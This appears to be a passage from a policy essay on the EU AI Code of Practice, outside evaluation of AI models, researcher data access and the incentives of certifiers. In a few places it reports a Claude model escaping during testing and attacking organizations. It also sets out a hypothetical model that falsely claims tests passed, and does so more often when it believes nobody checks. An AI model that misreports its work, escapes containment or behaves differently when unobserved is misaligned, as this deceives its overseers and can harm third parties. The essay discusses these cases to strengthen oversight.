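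Most harm also falls outside the audits. The federal texts define a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An IVO looking for such risks would have no reason to check whether a chatbot gives bad advice about gas heaters, so the developer of the tenant's chatbot could meet every audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act without any outsider testing the advice that put her in hospital. A voluntary scheme that covered ordinary injuries and limited protection to the risks an outsider has actually checked, as in Minnesota's bill, would still be useful.

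## The EU Code of Practice: easier proof of compliance in return for outside evaluation

The European Union offers developers a reward that does not affect injured people's claims. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document how the models were built and tested, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

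The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more, and a developer that signs it (a signatory) can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The provisions on outside evaluation are in the safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, set out ten commitments in that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

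### What a signatory gains

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act let developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission reports that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways.

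In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that developers that haven't signed the Code compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It warns that these developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission intends to focus on whether they are following the Code. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, but this ended when its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

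Developers could benefit a lot from fewer requests for access. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, argued in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the draft rules for these proceedings gave trade secrets too little protection when third parties asked to see the Commission's file. It also objected that the Commission would have broad discretion over what to redact. A developer with the same concerns might prefer to choose its own evaluators.

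Signing may also reduce a fine. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take commitments made under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount, but the article doesn't specify a discount.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and so a maximum fine of €600 million, expects a 5% chance of a €200 million fine. That is an average cost of €10 million. If its commitments under the Code lowered the fine by a fifth, it would save €2 million on average. Outside testing of several risks in several models a year could easily cost more than that, so the discount alone would be a weak reason to sign. The developer would save another €3.2 million on average if signing also lowered its chance of a fine from 5% to 3%.

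Signatories also get some influence over what the Code means in practice. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce to help apply the Code consistently. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, chairs it. The taskforce could settle on sensible meanings for vague terms such as "adequate access", or developers could use it to argue for the least demanding reading.

The code has no deadline for signing, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer could stay out while nobody is enforcing the rules and sign once it worries about an investigation. The Commission would then have to decide how much credit to give it for signing late.

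### What signing doesn't give

The AI Act gives its strongest recognition to harmonized standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator must start by assuming that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Signatories to the Code get no such presumption, and the Code's opening objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission might still find it awkward to punish a developer that had faithfully followed a code the Commission had found adequate. But a signature alone proves very little, because the developer also has to show that it kept its commitments.

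The Code gives developers no defense against injury lawsuits. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. As in an American product liability claim, the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Neither the directive nor the AI Act exempts the Code's signatories from this liability.

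Suppose the tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide had lived in Lyon, and the chatbot had reached the market after that date. Once she had presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a French court could order the developer to disclose relevant documents, with some protection for trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would have to presume that the product was defective. Under the Code, signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after a model's release, so a signatory could have a lot to disclose. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, but a court could probably still order the developer to hand over its own copy.

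An outside evaluator's report could also undermine one of the developer's main defenses. The directive generally lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be almost impossible to argue if a report had described the defect before the accident. However, the developer would gain little by refusing the evaluation, because the defense depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not on whether the developer looked for it.

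Signing the Code might help a developer indirectly. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. If courts count Article 55 among those rules, a developer could use its record under the Code to argue that it had not broken them. This argument would matter more in a case about a cyberattack than in one about a gas heater, because Article 55 addresses large-scale risks.

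Applied to the earlier numerical example, the Code does not lower the chance of liability after testing, and may raise it slightly by producing more records. The example fits less well here, though, because Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them and document the results whether or not they sign the Code. Signing adds the outside evaluator's report to records they must already keep.

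### Outside evaluation before release

A signatory must fully assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market, and again after certain major changes. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, both the signatory's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. The Code defines evaluators as "independent external" if they do not depend on the signatory for finance, operations or management, and reach their conclusions free from its control.

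Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for and experience in testing models, so a biologist who has never evaluated a model would not qualify alone. Evaluators must also have proper information security and agree to protect commercial secrets.

The signatory then has to give them what its own evaluation teams are entitled to:

- **Access** to the model, including, "as appropriate", its internal signals, raw outputs and reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
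- **Information** such as the instructions the model runs under, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Time** to design, run and analyze the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Resources**, including computing power to repeat tests, and engineering help to fix bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

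Evaluators could get grey-box or even white-box access, but a signatory can argue that shallower access is appropriate for a particular test, or that deeper access would be a security risk. Under the Code, signatories must weigh that risk and take suitable precautions. They also may not store or analyze the evaluators' test runs without permission, since a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model to answer them.

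Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. They must also look for other systemic risks. When the third draft appeared, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe objected that developers could still choose whether to consider the most serious risks to fundamental rights (Kroet, 2025, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*). The final text includes discrimination and privacy among the examples signatories should draw on when they list possible risks, but not among the four they must always assess.

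The signatory, not the evaluators, decides whether to release the model. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to the AI Office, and must hold back or restrict a model that fails them. It must also report to the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced its decision. These rules formally tie the reward to fixing serious problems, but a signatory with lenient criteria could still release a model over the evaluators' objections. The public would then depend on the AI Office to notice.

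The AI Office is in a fairly good position to do so, because the signatory must describe the access and resources it gave evaluators, explain why it chose those evaluators and attach any available reports. The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. Evaluators are supposed to control the publication of their findings, but only within the confidentiality agreements they have signed.

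### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to models already on the market. Signatories must provide the most capable version on sale, its reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They can provide access over the internet, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by letting anyone download the model.

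This access is shallower than the access before release, because the measure doesn't mention the model's internal signals, but it is still much more than the public interface offers. Samwald and colleagues also require signatories to publish their criteria for judging applications. An applicant could then at least see why a developer had turned her down, although the developer still writes the criteria and decides how many people to admit.

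The same measure includes a non-retaliation promise, the kind of "safe harbor" that protects researchers. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against evaluators because of their tests or what they publish, which rules out closing their accounts as well as suing them. Evaluators keep this protection if they meet five conditions:

- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission.
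- They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't pass it on, and delete it as soon as they legally can.
- They don't intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety or security.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone, though publishing under an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.
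- They follow the developer's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

That procedure cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. Six weeks is a reasonable time to repair many flaws, and evaluators get a date after which they can normally publish. The developer can delay publication longer if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would make the risk materially worse. Some of the most serious findings would meet that condition, and the Code sets no maximum delay for them.

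The promise also comes with no right of appeal under the Code if a developer closes an evaluator's account and accuses her of endangering the public. She could complain to the AI Office, which may take an interest if it suspects the developer of breaking its commitments. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues had wanted someone other than the company to judge good faith. The promise appears only in the measure on released models, so it is unclear whether pre-release evaluators can rely on it. Researchers whom the developer hasn't accepted as evaluators probably can't, and this gap matters more for independent research than for commissioned audits.

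### When a signatory can do without outside evaluators

Signatories don't need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's models, which are, from largest to smallest, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic showed that Opus was safe and put similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku, it would have little left to do for the two smaller models.

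Suppose a developer has put its largest model through the full process, with outside testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks. A month later it wants to release a smaller model. The small model scores no higher than the large one on every relevant biology benchmark, has the same safeguards, and creates no reasonably foreseeable new way to misuse biology, so the developer can skip the outside biology tests. But the small model was trained heavily on programming and scores clearly higher than the large one on a hacking benchmark. The developer still needs outside evaluators for cyberattacks, because the exception applies separately to each risk.

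The exception saves scarce evaluators from testing nearly identical products. However, the developer runs the benchmarks itself, and they can be "light-weight". The exception also requires that there be no *known* differences between the models that could materially increase the risk, which gives the developer some reason not to look for them. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty.

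Another problem is that the model used for comparison may never have had an outside evaluation. Any model that was on the market before the safety chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference, provided the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model can also serve if it completed the process without outside evaluators because the developer found none. The first route cannot exempt a leading model of late 2026, which will be far more capable than anything from early 2025, but it could exempt cheap, smaller models that reach far more people.

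The exception also removes the duty to give evaluators free access after release. Researchers could therefore lose access to the smaller model's helpful-only version, at least for the exempt risk. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. The smaller model can stay on sale in the meantime unless its risks have become unacceptable.

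The other exception applies when a signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in March and starts looking in January for someone to test it for harmful manipulation. It keeps a public call open for 20 business days, the period the Code suggests. Two groups reply. One has no secure way to handle the model, and the other has no staff available until May. The developer can release the model in March without an outside test for manipulation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why no qualified evaluator was available.

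The developer in this example did nothing wrong, but another could get the same result by making its offer unattractive. A low fee, a short deadline or strict limits on publication would put off many good evaluators. The Code requires adequate time and resources, so the AI Office could reject the excuse, but it would have to examine the terms of the call as well as the number of replies. This exception should become harder to use as the field grows.

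Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for support or resources to meet the pre-release and post-release requirements. This help could matter more to a start-up than a reduced fine.

### How outside evaluation survived the drafting

The Code's first draft, in November 2024, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by testers including the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder. The second draft, in December, expected developers to give external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing power, and "non-restrictive" access to models, according to Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*.

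Industry groups argued that the drafters had no right to ask for this. CCIA Europe complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment while negotiating the AI Act. Google made a similar complaint to Germany's finance ministry in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, adding that such assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Microsoft pointed to Recital 114 of the Act, which mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

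The Act doesn't require outside evaluation, as critics of the requirement said, but it doesn't require anyone to sign the Code either. A developer that trusts its own testers can stay out and defend its methods to the Commission, so the drafters could reasonably ask signatories for outside evaluation in return for easier proof of compliance. The critics' argument becomes stronger if the Commission treats the Code as the minimum for everyone. A developer that has to explain every departure from the Code, including the lack of external evaluators, may not feel very free to stay out.

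Other critics thought the drafters had asked for too little. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft and wanted firm requirements and protocols for independent evaluation.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) kept outside assessment both before and after release. It had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final safety chapter. DOT Europe, a lobby group for internet companies, told Kroet that the draft was somewhat better but that mandatory outside assessment "unfortunately remains".

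Microsoft proposed a compromise in April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It wanted the Code only to encourage external assessment before release, and only when a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacked enough expertise of its own, and qualified assessors were available. Two of these conditions resemble the exceptions in the final text, which excuse models no riskier than an earlier one and developers that cannot find an evaluator. The final Code has no exception for developers with enough expertise. This matters because the largest developers could nearly always have claimed one, and their models most need an outside check.

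Microsoft also objected to the draft's emphasis on white-box and grey-box access, and to fixed qualifications for evaluators when no standards existed for judging them. It argued that expert assessors of these risks were scarce, and that making developers hire them would use up resources without clearly improving safety. This was a better objection than the legal one, because a rushed test by a weak evaluator can give false reassurance. But a field with no guaranteed customers has trouble training more experts, and a requirement that makes an exception when qualified evaluators can't be found still gives people a reason to enter the field.

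In May, a joint industry statement published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, still listed mandatory third-party involvement among the requirements that went beyond the Act. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that some large developers had already said they would not sign an earlier version, and that the Commission could impose common rules of its own if the Code failed. Developers could therefore put pressure on the drafters by threatening not to sign, but they also had a reason to want a code they could accept.

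The final text, published on July 10, 2025, now called for evaluators to get "adequate" access and included the post-release promise against retaliation, with its exceptions. CCIA Europe still called the burden on developers disproportionate in *AI Act* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that members of the European Parliament complained of late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. The complaint about transparency also applies to outside evaluation, because the less signatories publish, the harder it is for anyone but the AI Office to tell whether an evaluation was serious.

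### Who signed, and what they have done

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By signing, Google and Microsoft accepted outside evaluation, which they had lobbied against. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies, and the safety chapter is unlikely to apply to them, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many models outsiders will test.

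Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It apparently found outside evaluation easier to accept than some other parts of the Code. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are not on the list of signatories either.

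The Code has also become a standard for judging companies that didn't sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's requirements for external evaluators with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and those three Chinese companies. A developer that refuses to sign can therefore still be compared unfavorably with others, though bad publicity is a much smaller threat than a fine.

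The best-documented outside evaluations since then come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they can fall well short of the Code's example of 20 business days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a week of outside testing before its release in September 2025, when the Act's duties already applied. This was not necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are an example, a familiar test may need less time, and the Commission was still giving signatories a year to adapt. But if a week remained normal after August 2026, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why.

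Both companies began to admit embedded evaluators in 2026, which could help them meet the Code's time and access requirements. The Code probably did not cause these arrangements, since Anthropic gave other reasons for its own and OpenAI's followed the Hugging Face break-in. An embedded evaluator's work also counts under Appendix 3.5 only if it tests the right model for the right risk before release.

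Access after release is harder to judge from public information. Signatories send most of their evidence to the AI Office, and a developer can admit few or many evaluators without announcing it. Measure 3.5 does require signatories to publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. A researcher who cannot find a signatory's criteria could reasonably ask the AI Office whether that signatory is keeping its commitments. General programs that give researchers free credits to use a model would not be enough to meet those commitments unless they also offered the model's reasoning text and its least protected version.

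### The first test of enforcement

The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, require access or order a recall until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The first companies to attract its attention were two signatories: OpenAI, over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the rules.

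People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

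Signing the code doesn't spare a developer the regulator's scrutiny after a serious incident, and nobody promised that it would. A more useful comparison would be a similar incident at a developer that had refused to sign. If the Commission questioned that developer sooner, demanded more of it or fined it more heavily, signing would have a measurable value. There is no such case yet, nor any fine that would show how much weight the Commission gives to commitments under Article 101.

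The outcome may depend on whether the AI Act covers the two incidents, which is a separate question from signing the code. Lawyers dispute this because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

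Signing the Code might even hurt a developer on this point. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code cannot extend the Act, so the Commission can't fine a company just for breaking one of these commitments if the Act exempts the activity. But if the Act applies, the Commission could use the company's commitments to show what a careful developer should have done. A developer that hadn't signed could more easily argue that nobody had expected such precautions during a test.

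The Commission could still make signing worthwhile through the way it handles these cases. If it gave OpenAI substantial credit for METR's brief and restricted investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, other signatories would learn that they need not allow anything more thorough. Developers would have a financial reason to give outsiders the time and access that the Code describes if the Commission reduced fines only for companies that had done so.

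## How certification audits differ from independent research

Most of the laws and bills that reward or require outside access are written for auditors. In its July 2026 analysis of SB 813, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed seven other California bills from 2025 and 2026 that called for independent audits at some stage, mostly to check whether companies were following the bills' rules. SB 813 defines an audit as a check of internal controls. These bills offer little to academics who want to study other questions about a model.

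The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates the largest online platforms and search engines, treats independent audits and data access for researchers as separate duties (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

| | Certification audit | Independent research |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | A law, a standard or the developer's own safety policy | The researcher |
| Who chooses the examiner | Usually the developer, sometimes from an official list | Researchers volunteer, but the developer can turn them away |
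| Who pays | Usually the developer | Mostly universities and grants, sometimes with free use of the model |
| How deep access goes | Records, staff and systems, as far as the audit needs them | Usually the public interface |
| How long it lasts | Days or weeks, often repeated each year | Often a year or more |
| Who controls publication | A regulator may see the full report, and the public usually gets a summary or a redacted copy | The researcher, unless she has signed an agreement that limits her |

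Auditors answer a narrow question, which makes their findings useful to officials. Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. A paper showing that a model flatters its users more in long conversations might matter more to the public, but a regulator couldn't tell from it whether anyone had broken a rule.

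A certification standard covers only the problems its writers thought of. In 2020, Twitter users whom nobody had hired to test the site noticed that its automatic cropping tool favored white faces over Black faces and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed it.

The economic case for rewarding research is also stronger. An audit certificate mainly benefits the developer that paid for it, whereas a new way to detect deception in AI models helps every developer and their users. The company that hosts the research bears much of the cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. It also takes a greater legal risk, because any plaintiff's lawyer can read a published paper, while an audit report may stay confidential until a court orders the developer to hand it over.

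### A university team and a certified model

Suppose a professor and two doctoral students suspect that a popular model, when asked to write and test a program, sometimes says the tests passed when it never ran them. An IVO has certified the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The certificate is accurate, but it doesn't cover whether the model reports its own work truthfully.

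The team starts with the public interface. It sends the model 20,000 programming tasks, half of them with a note that a person will check the logs. The model gives false reports in 2% of the tasks with the note and 9% of those without it. This is a striking difference, but it doesn't prove deception, because the model may simply do sloppier work when a request seems less demanding. To find out, the team asks the developer for:

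- the model's full reasoning text, which might include a plan to skip the tests and report success anyway;
- its internal signals, since Goyal and colleagues found that seeing one hidden layer made the crucial difference in detecting lies;
- copies of the model saved at several points in training, which could reveal when the behavior began.

The IVO may have seen the reasoning text and internal signals, but it had no reason to use them for this purpose, and its confidentiality agreement probably stops it from sharing them. The developer can refuse all three requests and keep its certificate. It can also close the team's accounts, or replace the model four months into the study so that the team can't repeat its experiment. After either step, the developer would still have the presumption in Minnesota's bill, and its audit would be no less relevant under SB 813. A signatory to the EU Code would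 have to provide the reasoning text free of charge under Measure 3.5, but only to evaluators it had accepted.

A legislature could help with this problem by adding deception to the risks that IVOs check, but that would not help the next team study a question nobody has thought of yet. However, an auditor can find out from the company's records whether it followed its own rules before release. The university team could run experiments for years without learning this.

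### What happened with social media data

Social media researchers have struggled with access for longer. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Both companies had provided these services voluntarily.

The nearest American precedent for rewarding research access is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which Senator Chris Coons has proposed in four versions since 2021. All four would require large platforms to share data with approved researchers, but the legal consequences of sharing differ between versions.

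The 2021 draft offered platforms immunity, which a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons describes "as a reward for granting researcher access". The immunity covered only claims arising from the release of the data itself, such as a user's complaint about privacy, so a family could still sue over what a platform had shown their daughter. The draft also penalized refusal by limiting Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A platform that refused to provide data for an approved project would lose that shield in cases where its refusal had significantly contributed to the harm.

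The first version introduced as a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), kept both. But the threat would have been hard to carry out, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a court first had to issue a final order against the platform, and the refusal had to be a "direct and substantial contributor" to the harm. If a platform withheld data about how it recommends dieting videos and a teenager later developed an eating disorder, her lawyer would probably have to show that researchers would have found the problem, that the platform would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have protected her. The clause also seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to platforms' duties under section 6(a), but those duties had moved from section 6 in the 2021 draft to section 4 in the bill.

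The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (PATA) of 2023 dropped the threat, as Perrino (2023) noted in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, but kept the narrow immunity. Coons and Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the latest version in December 2025. It still protects platforms that comply, according to PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, and ModernAction's *Understanding S3292* reports that it does not change Section 230. Congress has not passed any version, so researchers have not received any data through PATA.

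The immunity would probably have been a weak incentive, because it only removed a risk that sharing the data had created. The Section 230 clause was potentially much stronger, because under it a platform could lose its protection from other lawsuits. An AI law could copy that idea without raising the difficult question of causation. For example, Minnesota could deny its proposed presumption to any developer that refuses an approved research project.

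The EU requires platforms to give researchers access to data and offers them nothing in return. In *Finally, Access*, Ohme and Seiling (2026) describe two routes under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. One covers publicly available data, and the other lets vetted researchers request non-public data, such as records of what users saw and how a platform moderated content. A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

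Researchers who want non-public data apply through national regulators. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán usually makes the final decision, because most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland. The European Commission (2025) requires applicants to belong to a research institution, protect the data, ask only for what they need to study risks to society, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can then ask for changes, and the process allows for mediation, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

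This route opened in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by the following May, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained any data. *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a request by researchers who had already published on Article 40. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected it on most of the criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as researchers, were independent of commercial interests, or could keep the data secure.

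By September, regulators had not approved any request for non-public data, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Platforms had lobbied hard against the rules, but these requests stalled before any platform had to answer them, so a reward for platforms would not have fixed the delay. The system was less than a year old, and the first approvals may make later ones quicker.

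Article 40 now also applies to part of an AI product. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The new duties, including audits and data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). If the university team were studying ChatGPT, it could apply for data about how the product searches the web, but it would have trouble getting data about false reports on programming tasks.

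### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed fairly open terms for evaluators in a policy framework for governments. The proposed law would require the largest developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would receive unredacted copies of the latest risk report and of the documents describing each model's abilities and tests, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions.

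The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report. She would have to say whether the report's analysis was rigorous, whether the developer had good reasons for its redactions, and whether she disagreed about the level of risk. She could not reveal confidential information such as a model's architecture or size. Otherwise she could generally publish what she liked, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review.

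A legislature could give credit only to developers that accept these terms. The right to complain in public is particularly valuable because a developer that obstructed the evaluator would risk public criticism. But the university team would need more. The evaluator reviews the developer's assessment of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates research. Deception could come up under loss of control, but she would be checking the developer's report rather than investigating a question of her own. A developer could also meet the requirement with one evaluator and refuse access to everyone else. The terms don't specifically include access to reasoning text, internal signals or copies of the model from earlier in training, although the framework would let a regulator act if an evaluator had too little time or access to do a sound evaluation.

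Anthropic proposes making these terms a legal duty, and its framework opposes rewarding companies that follow a federal regime with immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. The company has been less demanding elsewhere. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* only states an aim to submit the company's risk reports to independent review, and the draft bill that leaked in October would have let evaluators certify themselves.

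### Earning credit through an intermediary

PATA and the DSA both put a public body between the researcher and the company. An AI law could do the same and give developers credit for the access they provide.

The government would first accredit an intermediary. Under PATA, the National Science Foundation would judge the scientific merit of each project and the FTC would set the privacy and security rules. A nonprofit with secure computers might also serve as the intermediary, as long as it didn't depend on developers for income. The intermediary's staff would need to understand both AI research and security, because without both they would approve dangerous requests or reject good ones.

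The university team would then apply to the intermediary, describing its question, funding, security and the access it needs. The developer would have no vote on the application. Since the European system has stalled at this stage, the law should set a deadline for decisions and let applicants correct an incomplete form without starting again. Researchers should also be able to use one security check for several developers. Under the DSA, a team that wants to compare platforms must apply separately for each one.

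Suppose the intermediary approves the project and asks the developer for a year's access to the reasoning text, the internal signals and three saved copies of the model. PATA would let a platform object that it could not supply the data, that supplying it would create significant security or privacy problems, or that the safeguards were too weak. An AI developer would probably object on security grounds often, and sometimes rightly, because a thief could use a saved copy of a powerful model. The intermediary could then have the team work on the developer's premises. The intermediary would also need to check that the team was testing the same model that customers use, since a developer could quietly supply a better-behaved one. After the study starts, the developer should be able to end it only over a breach of the security rules, as in PATA, and the intermediary should review that decision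 promptly.

Someone would also have to check the team's paper for trade secrets before publication. PATA's 2021 draft let platforms see papers in advance and object to them, and a new FTC office would decide disputes. The 2022 and 2023 versions left the review to the FTC. FTC review would be safer for AI research too, because a developer might claim that an embarrassing finding was a trade secret.

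The intermediary would keep a public record of each request, what the developer granted or refused, and why. PATA's annual report to Congress would have listed the data that platforms were required to provide, which might differ from what researchers received. A simple approval rate would also be easy to manipulate. A developer that received ten requests could grant the eight that needed only free queries, refuse the two that needed internal signals, and report an 80% approval rate. If the intermediary approved no projects, as happened in the first months of the European scheme, every developer would have a perfect record because none had received a request. Developers should therefore earn credit only for access that researchers have received.

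At the end of the year, the intermediary would give the developer a certificate listing that access. The certificate shouldn't state that the model is safe, since the team may have found that it is dangerous. It also shouldn't depend on favorable findings, because developers would then look for researchers who were unlikely to find problems.

Such a certificate would be a poor defense in an injury case, because a developer that let a university study false reports about programming may still have ignored an engineer's warning about gas heaters. A regulator could instead reduce fines for developers with a good record of access, so that injured people would not pay for the reward. In the earlier European example, reducing a possible fine by a fifth saved the developer €2 million on average. If each research team cost €300,000 in computing and staff time, that would pay for six teams. But it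 would not persuade a developer that expected one damaging paper to cost it €5 million in lawsuits and lost sales. To get researchers into that company, a legislature would have to require access or take away a legal protection the company valued.

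## Whether certifiers paid by developers can be independent

Most laws and bills that reward or require audits let the developer choose and pay its auditor. An auditor that refuses a certificate may lose the client to a competitor, and developers have more reason to shop around if the certificate also protects them in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that certifiers competing for business under SB 813 would have an incentive to lower their standards.

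### How two certifiers can drive standards down

Suppose two certifiers, Alder and Birch, have five developers each as clients. Each certifier charges $1 million for a certificate and spends $700,000 on the audit, which leaves a profit of $300,000 per client, or $1.5 million a year. Every developer's system has the hazard from the earlier numerical example, and both certifiers insist on the $1 million repair, so getting a certificate costs a developer $2 million.

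Birch then decides the repair is unnecessary. It also shortens its tests, which cuts its costs to $400,000 per audit, and lowers its fee to $900,000. Its certificate gives the same legal protection as Alder's for $1.1 million less. If the developers care only about money, all ten move to Birch, which earns $5 million a year while Alder earns nothing. Alder has to copy Birch or close. If it copies Birch, the two keep undercutting each other until they reach the shallowest audit the regulator will accept.

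Nobody in this example lies or takes a bribe, and Birch may sincerely believe the repair was excessive. Alder could keep some clients if the developers' customers knew its certificate meant more, but a court that treats all certificates alike gives developers no reason to pay extra.

Several things could stop the fall:

- **Liability for certifiers.** An unrepaired system has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm. If a careless certifier had to pay a tenth of that, each lenient certificate would cost Birch $1 million on average, twice what it earns from one. But if Birch had only $4 million to its name, the average cost would be $400,000, and leniency would still pay. Certifiers would need insurance, and their insurers would then have a reason to check their methods.
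- **Loss of designation.** One year of leniency earns Birch an extra $3.5 million. If it could otherwise expect ten more years of honest profits, worth $15 million, the threat of losing its designation deters it only if the chance of that is above about 23%.
- **Random assignment.** If a regulator assigns certifiers by lot, Birch can't win clients by being lenient. It can still save $300,000 on each audit by doing less work.
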